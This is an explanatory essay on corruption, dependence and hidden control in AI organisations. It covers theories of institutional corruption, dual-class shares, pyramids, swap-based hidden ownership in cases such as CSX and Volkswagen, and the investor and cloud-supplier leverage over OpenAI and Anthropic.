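# Preventing bought influence and hidden control in AI organisations

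## What do corruption and hidden control mean in an AI organisation?

An AI organisation is a company, charity or other body that develops artificial intelligence systems. The largest, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train general-purpose models, sell access to them and decide, mostly for themselves, when a model is safe enough to release. A board formally governs each one, but other people can come to steer it, such as an investor whose money the company cannot do without, or an executive who controls what the directors read. Some of this is corruption in the ordinary sense, but some of it breaks no law, which makes it harder to define and prevent.

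Transparency International's *What is corruption?* uses the usual definition of corruption, the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. Entrusted power is authority that someone holds on behalf of others, such as a director's vote or a manager's right to sign contracts. A founder abuses entrusted power if she steers her company's contracts to her brother's firm, but not if she wastes her own savings.

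Some scholars define corruption more broadly than others. Klitgaard (1998), in *International Cooperation Against Corruption*, describes it most broadly as "the misuse of office for unofficial ends" and finds it in private firms as well as governments. Dobson et al., in a University of Sussex working paper, narrow the definition by adding harm to the public interest. This addition matters for an AI laboratory because a payment that shortens a safety test may hurt people who never dealt with the company, whereas a kickback on office furniture costs the shareholders a little money.

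Hidden control is the power to determine an organisation's decisions without the board, the members or the public knowing who holds it. Someone may hide their control out of conviction, without seeking private gain. A founder who is given extra votes by the company's published charter may have too much control, but it is not hidden.

### Bribes, conflicts of interest and dependence

If a chip supplier pays a laboratory's purchasing manager $50,000 to sign its contract, the payment is a bribe because both parties knowingly exchange a personal benefit for an official act.

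A director of the laboratory who owns shares in the supplier and votes on the contract has a conflict of interest, even if nobody pays anyone. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, defines this as a clash between an entrusted duty and the private interest of the person who bears it. The conflict exists even if she votes exactly as she would have without the shares, because it lies in the risk that they might influence her. The US Institute of Medicine made this explicit in its 2009 definition, quoted in Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest*, which refers to circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence judgement about a primary one. The Institute counted professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends as secondary interests alongside money, so a researcher who badly wants her model to be released also has a secondary interest.

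In a third case, a single investor pays for most of the laboratory's computing power. The investor asks for nothing, but the managers know that next year's money depends on the investor, and a safety test planned for three months takes three weeks. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, calls this dependence corruption, in which an institution drifts from its purpose because it relies on a funder, even though nobody breaks the law. He writes about the US Congress, and Harvard Magazine's *Lawrence Lessig explains how money corrupts Congress* (2012) explains that he does not mean cash bribes.

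*Institutional Corruptions* (Lessig, 2013) uses an imaginary country called Lesterland to show how an institution can be corrupt even if all its members are decent. Lesterland resembles the United States but holds two elections. Only people named Lester, about 0.05% of the population, vote in the first, and candidates must do extremely well in it to stand in the second, where every citizen votes. The citizens have the final say, but every candidate has a strong reason to please the Lesters and to avoid changing the system that gives them power. Lessig argues that campaign donors are America's Lesters. The framers of the Constitution wanted representatives to depend on "the People alone", so a second, conflicting dependence corrupts the design.

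Dennis Thompson, the political theorist who developed the wider idea of institutional corruption in the 1990s, thinks that dependence is too narrow a test. Lobbyists who travel with a politician may get access that other citizens lack even if he doesn't depend on them. In *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, Thompson (2018) instead proposes three marks: the gain serves the institution more than the person, the advantage given in return is access more than a specific favour, and the link between the two tends to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures, whatever anyone's motives. In the third case above, the gain is computing power, the advantage might be a regular seat in planning meetings, and the procedure subverted is the safety test. Some evidence supports the emphasis on access. Thompson reports that studies have generally found no significant correlation between campaign contributions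 and recorded votes, but have found that big contributors get more access.

Some theorists reject the idea of corruption without a corrupt person. Seumas Miller, for example, holds that corruption requires an agent who foresaw the damage or could have avoided contributing to it. Thompson replies that this misses people who act openly and reasonably believe that they are doing their jobs. Lessig still holds individuals responsible, but he faults a member of Congress for failing to change the system rather than for raising money within it.

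These ideas are hard to apply to AI organisations. Lessig can identify the improper dependence because he knows which one the founders intended. An ordinary company is supposed to depend on its investors, so pressure from them may count as corruption only if the company has promised to serve something else. Unlike a bribe, the money is also something the organisation needs. Thompson concludes that reformers must find another source for it, as when an auditing firm avoids relying on one client's fees.

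### Klitgaard's formula

Robert Klitgaard, an economist who has worked on corruption since the 1980s, compressed its causes into a formula:

C = M + D − A

Klitgaard defines corruption as monopoly plus discretion minus accountability, and applies this formula to public, private and nonprofit bodies. He treats corruption as a crime of calculation, in which many officials will give in when the bribe is large, the chance of being caught is small and the penalty is light.

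Suppose four executives at a laboratory decide on model releases. They hold a monopoly over early access to a model that nobody else sells, so a trading firm that wants it two months before its rivals can get it only from them. They have discretion if no written rule fixes who gets access, how long testing lasts or what counts as a pass. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) borrows the political scientist Mark Bovens's three-part account of accountability, which requires that an independent body can observe the conduct, demand a justification and impose consequences. Publishing a safety report lets such a body observe some of the conduct but gives it no power to impose consequences. Rost compared six AI governance arrangements and judged the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest design, though the ratings are one analyst's and he invites others to repeat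 them.

Klitgaard's formula is a heuristic and can't be used to calculate corruption, because monopoly, discretion and accountability have no common unit. Adding the terms is also doubtful, since a sum would let monopoly produce corruption alone, whereas Klitgaard says corruption tends to appear where monopoly, discretion and a lack of accountability occur *together*. *A Principal-Agent Model of Corruption* also describes his approach as "largely heuristic".

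Matthew Stephenson, another Harvard law professor, goes further in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"* (2014), calling the formula "affirmatively misleading". He accepts that competition, tight rules and more oversight may each reduce corruption in some circumstances, but says that neither the best theory nor the best evidence shows that they generally do. His worry about limiting discretion applies to the laboratory, where strict release criteria leave the four executives less discretion to sell but may also prevent a careful reviewer from holding back a model that passes every test and still troubles her.

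Klitgaard himself recommends the formula for "vulnerability assessments", which look for weak points before anyone exploits them, and he warns that red tape can do more harm than the corruption it prevents. Given Stephenson's criticism, the formula is still fairly sound as a list of things to ask about, but not as a law of cause and effect.

### Five legal forms

How accountable an organisation is depends heavily on its legal form, and above all on who appoints its directors and who can sue them. The rules vary by country, but American law, especially Delaware's, matters most for the large AI companies.

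In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors. Each share normally carries one vote, but the charter can give some shares more votes and others none. A holder's control rights (the power to appoint directors, veto decisions or change the rules) can therefore be out of proportion to their cash-flow rights (their share of the profits or sale value). Shareholders, but not employees or customers, can sue directors on the company's behalf for breaching their duties. Employees and customers can sue the company itself over a broken contract or an injury.

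A public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. Shareholders still elect the directors unless the charter provides otherwise. In Delaware, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The public that the purpose is meant to benefit cannot sue. PBC status therefore gives directors legal protection if they pursue the purpose, but puts little pressure on them to do so.

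A charity has no owners and may not distribute profits. In the United States it is usually a nonprofit corporation whose directors choose their successors, though in some charities members elect the directors. The state attorney general can sue directors who misuse the charity's assets, but donors and intended beneficiaries mostly cannot. In England the Charity Commission supervises charities. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls a public benefit corporation (PBC).

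A purpose trust is a trust that serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. It is run by trustees rather than directors. The trust deed sets out how they are appointed, and often the remaining trustees fill vacancies. If the trust holds voting shares in a company, the trustees help choose that company's directors, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust does at Anthropic. Common-law courts generally refused to uphold purpose trusts that were not charitable, because there was no beneficiary who could sue to enforce them. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some version, now permits many of these trusts and lets a person named in the deed or appointed by a court enforce the purpose.

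A cooperative belongs to its members, who may be its customers, workers or suppliers. They elect the directors, normally with one vote each regardless of how much capital they have invested, and in many jurisdictions they can sue directors much as shareholders can. None of the leading AI developers is a cooperative, but cooperatives have the longest record of separating voting power from capital.

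### Influence from outside and control from inside

Outsiders buy influence through transactions. An investor might take a stake with a veto, a cloud company might supply computing on credit, or a donor might pay for a research programme. These deals usually leave documents that somebody could disclose. Insiders accumulate control through their positions, which leaves fewer documents, and each step may look proper. For example, a chief executive sets the agenda for board meetings and recommends the directors who will later review his performance. A head of testing may be the only person who knows which tests a model failed.

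AI organisations are exposed to the first problem because they need so much capital. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that sum covers commitments stretching years ahead. Still, very few investors or suppliers can operate near that scale, and a laboratory cannot easily replace one that withdraws, so in Klitgaard's terms the funder also holds a monopoly.

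The second problem is that few people make the decisions. Frontier models are technically obscure, and companies keep much about them secret for commercial and security reasons, so perhaps only a handful of executives know enough to judge a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that no structure today connects the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. At most laboratories, they write, an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". They want each organisation to name a person who can halt a release, and to disclose whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. Their paper is a proposal and does not show that laboratories that name such a person behave better.

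The two problems also make each other worse. An executive who personally manages the relationships with the main backers becomes hard to dismiss, since they might withdraw their money if he leaves. A backer can also gain influence more easily if it needs to persuade only three or four people.

### Six candidate principles

Three international texts offer starting points for a remedy. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes corporate governance principles with the G20 and last revised them in 2023. The UN Convention against Corruption, which the General Assembly adopted in 2003, binds the states that have joined it. The International Cooperative Alliance, the world federation of cooperatives, adopted the current cooperative principles in 1995. None of them was written with AI laboratories in mind, and they differ on some points.

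1. Keep votes separate from money. Under the cooperative principles, members of a primary cooperative have equal votes, and outside capital may come in only on terms that preserve the members' control. The OECD takes no side on whether each share should carry one vote.

2. Disclose owners and side agreements. The OECD wants companies to reveal their beneficial owners, meaning the people who in fact own or control a holding whoever's name is on the register, as well as arrangements that give some shareholders outsized control. Article 12 of the UN Convention encourages transparency about who sets up and manages companies.

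3. Declare conflicts and step aside. Articles 7 and 8 of the Convention deal with the conflicts of public officials. The OECD covers directors, executives and related-party transactions, which are deals between an organisation and one of its insiders or an insider's business. Declaring is the weaker half of this principle; recusal means withdrawing from the decision altogether.

4. Appoint and fund overseers independently. Article 6 of the Convention requires states to give their anti-corruption bodies the necessary independence and resources, and the OECD expects external auditors to be independent of the companies they audit.

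5. Make protective rules hard to change. This has the thinnest basis of the six. The OECD gives shareholders a say in charter amendments, and the cooperative principles favour reserves that members cannot divide among themselves, but neither text demands a supermajority, a required share of votes larger than half. Entrenchment has a cost as well, because it preserves bad rules along with good ones.

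6. Give an outsider the power to enforce the rules. Article 35 of the Convention requires states to let people who have suffered damage from corruption sue those responsible. The OECD asks for effective redress for minority shareholders, who are at best half outsiders. The public behind a PBC's stated purpose has nobody in this role. A charity's beneficiaries have the attorney general, who may decide not to act.

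## How can a few people control an organisation they mostly do not own?

A founder or investor can control a company that mostly belongs to other people by separating votes from money. Cooperatives also separate the two, but they do it to give rich and poor members an equal say. In *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) describe a controlling-minority structure, in which one shareholder holds only a fraction of the cash-flow rights but cannot lose control to a takeover bid. They show that each of the three devices in the title can make that fraction arbitrarily small.

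### Extra votes, pyramids and cross-holdings

The simplest way is to give some shares more votes than others. Suppose a founder keeps 10 million shares with ten votes each and sells the public 90 million shares with one vote each. She has 100 million of the 190 million votes, about 53%, but owns only 10% of the company. Lawyers call this a dual-class company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX this way. Around 1990, the Swedish holding company Investor, which the Wallenberg family controlled, had about 95% of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux but less than 7% of its equity.

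A pyramid of companies can give a founder control even if every share has one vote. Suppose she owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of a second holding company, which owns 51% of an AI laboratory. She picks the first company's board, that board picks the second company's board, and the second board picks the laboratory's. Outsiders put up 49% of the money at each level but can always be outvoted. The founder's share of the laboratory's profits is only 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%. In general, a stake of s at each of n levels gives her sⁿ of the profits, so with five levels her share would be only about 3.5%.

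Control through a pyramid of companies doesn't always require a majority stake at each level. In the 1990s, Li Ka-shing's family held 35% of Cheung Kong, which held 44% of its main operating company, Hutchison Whampoa. This chain entitled the family to about 15% of Hutchison's cash flow. Because neither stake was a majority, the family's control depended on the other shareholders being too dispersed to outvote it. A small group can similarly take control of a cooperative when few members vote.

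In a cross-holding, two companies own shares in each other. Say the founder directly owns a fraction s of each company, and each company owns a fraction h of the other. She decides how both companies vote, so she controls both if s + h is more than half. Her fraction of the cash flow is s/(1 − h), because only 1 − h of each company's shares belong to anyone outside the pair. If she owns 10% of each company and the companies own 41% of each other, she controls 51% of the votes and receives about 17% of the cash flow. According to Bebchuk and colleagues, a common explanation for the popularity of cross-holdings in Asia is that they make it harder to see who is in charge.

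### Appointment rights, vetoes and borrowed votes

Some control rights depend little on how many shares someone owns. For example, a company's charter can let the holder of a particular share appoint directors. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board through one share with no economic rights, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

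A veto gives its holder less formal power than the right to make decisions, since the holder can block a sale or a new share issue but can't initiate either. Its practical power depends on what the company needs. An investor who can veto new fundraising has a great deal of power over a laboratory that must raise money every year, because the managers will want to know the investor's view before they propose anything.

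In a voting agreement, shareholders promise to vote together. Three investors with 17% each can form a 51% block and control the company. If they also agree that the majority among them decides how the block votes, any two of them can control the company with 34% between them. The agreement works like an ownership pyramid, but the share register shows only three medium-sized investors.

A proxy authorises someone to vote another person's shares. Most shareholders of large companies never attend a meeting, so the managers ask them for proxies and cast their votes for them. A founder can also ask early investors or employees for long-lasting proxies as a condition of getting shares. She then keeps the votes attached to shares she has given away or sold.

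### Measuring the power of a small block

A shareholder's percentage of the votes can be a poor guide to their power. The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by counting how many winning combinations of voters would lose if that voter left.

Suppose A, B and C hold 49, 49 and 2 of a company's 100 votes, and a decision needs 51. Any two of them have enough votes to win, and so do all three together. Both members of a winning pair are critical, because the pair loses if either one leaves. When all three vote together, nobody is critical, because the other two would still win. Each holder is therefore critical twice, out of six times in total, so the index gives each of them one third of the power, even though C has only 2 votes and A and B have 49 each.

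A small change in the voting threshold or in who holds the votes can change who has power. If the decision needs 67 votes instead of 51, it passes only if A and B both support it, and C has no power. If it still needs 51 but A buys two votes from B, A can decide alone, and B and C have no power. Banzhaf's best-known case was the county board of Nassau, New York, in the 1960s. One town had 21 of the 115 votes but could never change a result, because any two of the three largest members had a majority and none of the three could win with only the smaller members' support.

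The index assumes that every combination is equally likely, which is seldom true of shareholders. If C is A's old friend and always votes with her, A has working control with 49%. An outsider could therefore gain influence cheaply by befriending C, so checks for hidden control should cover whom the small holders depend on as well as the large stakes.

### Owning without votes and voting without owning

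In *The New Vote Buying*, Hu and Black (2006) showed how investors had learned to separate the right to vote a share from the gain when its price rises. The discussion so far has assumed that the same person has both. They call it hidden ownership when an investor has an economic stake that disclosure rules don't cover, and empty voting when an investor has many more votes than economic stake.

Hidden ownership usually relies on an equity swap. A fund and a bank sign a contract that refers to, for example, a million shares in a company. The bank promises to pay the fund any dividends and any rise in the share price, and the fund promises to pay the bank interest and any fall in the price. The bank normally buys a million shares to protect itself against price changes. The fund now gains and loses as if it owned the shares, while the bank has the votes but no real financial stake in how the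 company does. When a shareholder vote approaches, the fund can end the swap and buy the shares from the bank, or hope that the bank will vote to please a good customer. Perry, an American hedge fund, used swaps to hold a 16% economic stake in the New Zealand company Rubicon without disclosing it, which was lawful under New Zealand law, and acquired the shares when a shareholder election came.

The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a London hedge fund, did much the same at CSX, one of the largest American railroads. Judge Lewis Kaplan set out the facts in *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP*. TCI began buying swaps in October 2006, and by the end of March 2007 it had exposure to about 14% of CSX without buying any shares. It spread the swaps across eight banks so that none of them would hold more than 5% and have to report it. That autumn, when a fight over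 board seats looked likely, TCI moved swaps covering about 9% of CSX to Deutsche Bank and Citigroup. Christopher Hohn, who ran TCI, acknowledged that he had discussed whether these two banks might vote in TCI's favour.

Kaplan ruled in June 2008 that TCI had used the swaps in a scheme to evade disclosure, so he treated it as the owner of the banks' shares. He also found that TCI and another fund, 3G, had acted as a group for about ten months before they said so. But he concluded that precedent prevented him from blocking their votes and that he could only forbid further violations. McDermott's *Second Circuit Issues Opinion in CSX v. TCI* (2011) records that the funds' candidates won seats on the CSX board. Three years later, the appeal judges in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011) could not agree on when a swap makes someone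 an owner. They sent the question of whether the funds had formed a group back to Kaplan for more findings. They agreed with him that the votes should not be blocked, even though TCI had built its position unnoticed, because shareholders had had enough time to consider the late disclosure before the meeting.

On 26 October 2008, Porsche SE's *Porsche heads for domination agreement* (2008) disclosed that the company held 42.6% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5%, or 74.1% in total. If Volkswagen's share price rose above a fixed level, the options would pay Porsche the difference, which protected it against a rise while it kept buying shares. The German state of Lower Saxony owned about another 20%, so very few shares were left for anyone else. Short sellers, who had borrowed Volkswagen shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less, had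 to compete for those few, and the price rose from about €211 to €1,005 within days. *German regulator investigates Volkswagen shares manipulation*, from the trade publication Risk.net, explained that German law didn't require Porsche to disclose the options because they gave it no right to the shares themselves. Porsche blamed the short sellers for the price rise. It passed 50% of Volkswagen's votes the following January.

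In empty voting, a shareholder can vote shares while having little or no exposure to their price. In 2004 Perry owned 7 million shares in King Pharmaceuticals, which Mylan Laboratories had agreed to buy at a high price. Perry stood to make $28 million if Mylan's shareholders approved the deal, so it bought 9.9% of Mylan and used swaps and other contracts to cancel out its exposure to Mylan's share price. This made Perry Mylan's largest shareholder, even though it would gain more the more Mylan overpaid for King.

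An investor can also borrow shares and vote them. Laxey Partners, another hedge fund, owned about 1% of the property company British Land in 2002. It borrowed nearly 42 million shares just before the date that determined who could vote, and voted over 9% of the company's shares in favour of breaking it up. Some of the institutions that lent the shares did not know they had lent them.

Hu and Black think that empty voting can sometimes help, if it moves votes from passive owners to people who have studied the company, and they give Laxey as a possible example. It is unclear how common the practice is, though they had found just over twenty confirmed or rumoured cases by 2006. The law professor Jill Fisch told Scott (2007), a reporter for the radio programme Marketplace, that it works only when shareholder votes are binding, as in mergers and board elections, and that most are not binding.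 That limits how often empty voting can work, but mergers and board elections are the votes that decide who controls a company.

These techniques need a market price and a supply of shares to borrow, so they mostly threaten listed companies. In a private company, someone who wants to hide their stake can more easily hold shares through a shell company or a friend.

### What American law makes visible

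In the United States, a person or group that acquires more than 5% of a listed class of voting shares must disclose it publicly. Investors who want to influence the company must report who they are, how they paid for the shares and what they plan to do, on a form called Schedule 13D. *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), a rule from the US securities regulator, the SEC, cut the deadline for the first filing from ten days to five business days.

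The regulator had also proposed to treat some holders of cash-settled swaps as owners, which would have dealt with the question that divided the judges in the CSX appeal. It dropped that proposal and issued guidance instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Adopts Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*. Under the guidance, a swap or option can count as ownership if, for example, its holder has a right to get the shares within 60 days. Anyone who files a Schedule 13D must also list their cash-settled contracts, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Adopts Significant Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. An investor with 6% in shares and 10% in swaps therefore has to disclose both, but one with 4% in shares and the same swaps may not have to disclose either, provided the swaps give no say over the votes, give no right to the shares and are not part of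 a plan to evade the rule.

A stake in a private company normally triggers no such filing, but anyone can get a copy of the company's certificate of incorporation from the state where it is registered. In Delaware, the certificate sets out the classes of shares, the votes each class carries, and any special right of a class to elect directors or block decisions, but it does not name the shareholders.

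Congress tried to fill part of this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required millions of companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies under an interim rule. On 11 August 2026 it announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information it had collected about Americans. The permanent rule took effect three days later (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

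For AI companies, this loss is real but limited. The database was never open to the public, and the Act had always exempted large operating companies, so a big laboratory would not have had to report. But investigators now can't use the database to learn who owns or controls a small American shell company that holds part of a laboratory.

Many of the terms that give people control are in private contracts rather than the company's public certificate of incorporation. An investors' rights agreement might promise an investor regular financial information, an observer's seat at board meetings, or first refusal on new shares. A voting agreement lists who has promised to support whose candidate for the board. A trust deed may say who can remove the trustees or change the deed. These documents don't normally go into a public register while the company is private. Since 2024, Delaware law has also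 expressly allowed a company to give a shareholder vetoes by contract, without writing them into the certificate, so an outsider who reads only the certificate could miss the most important clause. A company that lists its shares has to publish its important shareholder agreements, but by then the people who made them may have been in control for years.

### Does concentrated control protect long-term aims?

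Founders usually defend extra votes by saying that shareholders are impatient. The corporate lawyer Martin Lipton argued for decades that institutional investors and takeover threats push managers to cut research to improve their next results. A founder who can't lose a vote can ignore that pressure, and at an AI laboratory she could delay a profitable model because it failed a safety test.

A second defence of dual-class shares is that they help companies grow. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A Comparative Analysis of Dual Class Share Structures* (2016) argues that under one share, one vote, a controlling owner may turn down a good investment because issuing new shares to pay for it would dilute her control. It adds that a controller with a smaller stake is less afraid of risky but potentially lucrative projects. That is an advantage for most companies, but it is less reassuring if the risks fall on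 people outside the company.

The case against letting a founder keep control with a small stake is that other shareholders bear most of the cost of her mistakes and cannot remove her through a takeover. A majority owner would bear most of that cost herself, and managers with few shares and no voting control can lose their jobs in a takeover.

Suppose a laboratory's founder can choose between two projects. Project X is worth $100 million, including $3 million that goes to her privately through a contract with another firm she owns. Project Y is worth $120 million and gives her nothing extra. If she owns half the laboratory, X brings her $51.5 million (half of $97 million, plus the $3 million) and Y brings her $60 million, so she chooses Y. If she owns a tenth, X brings her $12.7 million and Y brings her $12 million, so she chooses X. She then gains $0.7 million from choosing a project worth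 $20 million less than the alternative.

Bebchuk and colleagues put this in general terms. If the projects have total values V_X and V_Y, and X gives the controller an extra private benefit of ΔB, she picks the worse project X whenever

V_Y − V_X < ((1 − α)/α) × ΔB

If X gives a founder a private benefit worth 3% of X's value, and she owns half the company, she rejects Y only if Y is less than 3% better. The threshold is almost 20% for the founder at the top of the three-level pyramid, and 27% for a founder who owns a tenth of the company. The same reasoning applies to acquisitions. If buying a start-up brings the founder a private benefit worth 5% of the start-up's value, she will let her company overpay by up to 5% when she holds half of her company's shares, and by up to 45% when she holds a tenth. The benefit could be non-financial, such as the prestige of releasing a model first.

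This model describes the controller's temptation, and Bebchuk and colleagues note that actual losses depend on other restraints, such as the law and the controller's reputation. Hu and Black read the empirical studies as broadly supporting the worry, since a gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake predicts a lower company value.

The evidence from newly listed companies looks more favourable to founder control. Lichtenberg reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with dual-class shares outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while single-class companies underperformed by 2.4 points. In 2025, 41% of newly listed American companies had more than one class of shares. But founders with the most promising companies can demand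 the best terms, so the extra votes may not have caused the higher returns. Three years is also too short to show what happens once a founder becomes less effective.

Studies that follow companies for longer are less favourable to dual-class shares. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that dual-class companies start with higher valuations than similar single-class ones, but the premium fades as they age and tends to become a discount. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the SEC, reported in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies whose extra votes never expire traded at a significant discount to those whose extra votes had an end date. These are correlations too, though they fit the idea that a founder's judgement is most valuable early on and that founders often keep control as their stakes shrink.

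An end date is one remedy. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel suggest others, including a minimum stake for controllers and a duty to disclose how much of their stake a controller could sell without losing control. They disclose that Bebchuk had earlier served as an expert in litigation over Facebook's plan to issue a new class of shares.

These studies all measure value to shareholders, which is not quite what matters at a laboratory that has promised to serve the public. If the founder's extra votes expire at such a laboratory, control passes to ordinary shareholders, who may care less about safety than the founder did. An end date on those votes protects the laboratory's public purpose only if control then passes to someone who has a duty to uphold that purpose and no large stake in the profits.

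## What influence do investors, suppliers and governments gain over AI companies?

An investor or supplier can influence an AI laboratory without voting rights, because the laboratory needs money and computing power every year. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the same few companies have provided much of both. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. They and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*.

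Much of what outsiders know about such contracts comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer regulator. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships. The published version omits many confidential terms, and the staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

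### What the contracts let a backer demand

Buying shares is the most obvious way to gain influence. By early 2025 Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $2.55 billion. Amazon's and Google's shares carried no votes, but either company could still threaten to stay out of Anthropic's next funding round. Other investors might take a refusal as a warning from someone who knows the business well, so Anthropic could lose more than the money refused.

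A board seat gives an investor's nominee a vote on major decisions, though all directors owe their duties to the company. A board observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but cannot vote. An observer who learns that the directors may delay a release can still press them before they decide. Microsoft held an observer seat at OpenAI after the November 2023 leadership crisis and gave it up in July 2024, when a spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI.

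Consultation rights work similarly. In at least one of the three partnerships, the cloud company's executives could advise the laboratory and received advance notice of important decisions, but these rights did not let them block anything. FTC staff noted that backers used such rights to varying degrees.

Exclusivity and parity clauses restrict what a laboratory can do with its models. At least one contract effectively stopped a laboratory from releasing a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. Suppose a laboratory wanted to offer a risky model only through its own website for the first month, so that its staff could watch for misuse. A clause like this might force it to choose between releasing the model everywhere and not releasing it at all.

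Under a revenue share, the backer takes a cut of the laboratory's sales, sometimes including sales the laboratory makes directly. The backer loses income whenever the laboratory delays a product, so it has a reason to use its other rights to oppose delays.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares, often at a price fixed in advance. The lender can demand repayment when the note falls due, a serious threat to a company short of cash. If the company does well, the lender converts instead. Amazon's and Google's Anthropic notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at $70 to $78. A $1 million note at the higher conversion price becomes about 198,000 shares, worth almost $14 million at $70 each. Unconverted notes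 also make a lender's stake look smaller than it is. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, but that Amazon's share would rise to 23.8% if it converted everything.

Finally, the laboratory may promise to spend much of the investor's money on the investor's own servers, which FTC staff called circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the laboratory agrees to buy $4 billion of computing from it. If that computing costs $2.5 billion to provide, the cloud company has in effect paid $2.5 billion for a $4 billion stake and gained a large customer. One cloud company noted in internal documents that it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if its partner couldn't pay. The laboratory is in a weaker position, because it may have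 to postpone training a model if the supplier delivers late or gives scarce chips to the supplier's own researchers.

These partnerships also gave cloud companies access to the laboratories' models, training methods and financial data, and at least one let engineers work inside the partner company. A backer that could carry on without the laboratory can bargain harder with it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, once said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

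### When does influence count as control?

British merger law recognises three levels of control, which the law firm Macfarlanes describes in its analysis of the Microsoft case. Legal control normally means more than half the votes. An investor with fewer votes has de facto control if it determines the company's policy in practice. Material influence, the lowest level, means the investor can significantly affect the company's commercial policy without dictating it. A minority stake, a board seat or a contract the company depends on may be enough for material influence.

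The Competition and Markets Authority, or CMA, can review a partnership as a merger only if someone has gained one of these levels or moved up to a higher one. It concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, too long ago to review. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had not since moved up to de facto control, after weighing its investment, its role in governance and its supply of computing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority closed investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI partnership*. By then Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing.

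Joel Bamford, an executive director at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), warned that its decision to drop the Microsoft–OpenAI probe was about jurisdiction and did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. Some critics suspected political pressure. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove said that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*.

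The CMA had closed its two Anthropic cases in 2024 for other reasons. It found Anthropic's British business too small for the Amazon partnership to qualify for merger review, so it did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had. It concluded that Google had not acquired material influence. The three decisions are not a basis for ranking the backers' power, because the first depended partly on timing and the Amazon decision on size. A laboratory can also become steadily more dependent through ordinary purchases, none of which a merger regulator would review.

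### Anthropic's obligations in 2026

When the FTC gathered its documents, Anthropic had reportedly promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. Its October 2026 prospectus lists commitments to spend $110 billion with Amazon, $111 billion with Google and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The New York Times added up all of Anthropic's agreements for computing, chips and data centres and reached $807 billion over about a decade, though The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that some are conditional and the final cost could be lower.

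The Amazon contract runs until April 2036. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic can cancel it only if Amazon commits a material breach, and must pay the difference if it buys less than it promised. The promised purchases average about $11 billion a year. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons, its revenue would probably fall but it would owe Amazon the same amount. Anthropic's managers could feel this pressure without anyone at Amazon saying anything, which makes it a good example of the conditions for Lessig's dependence corruption.

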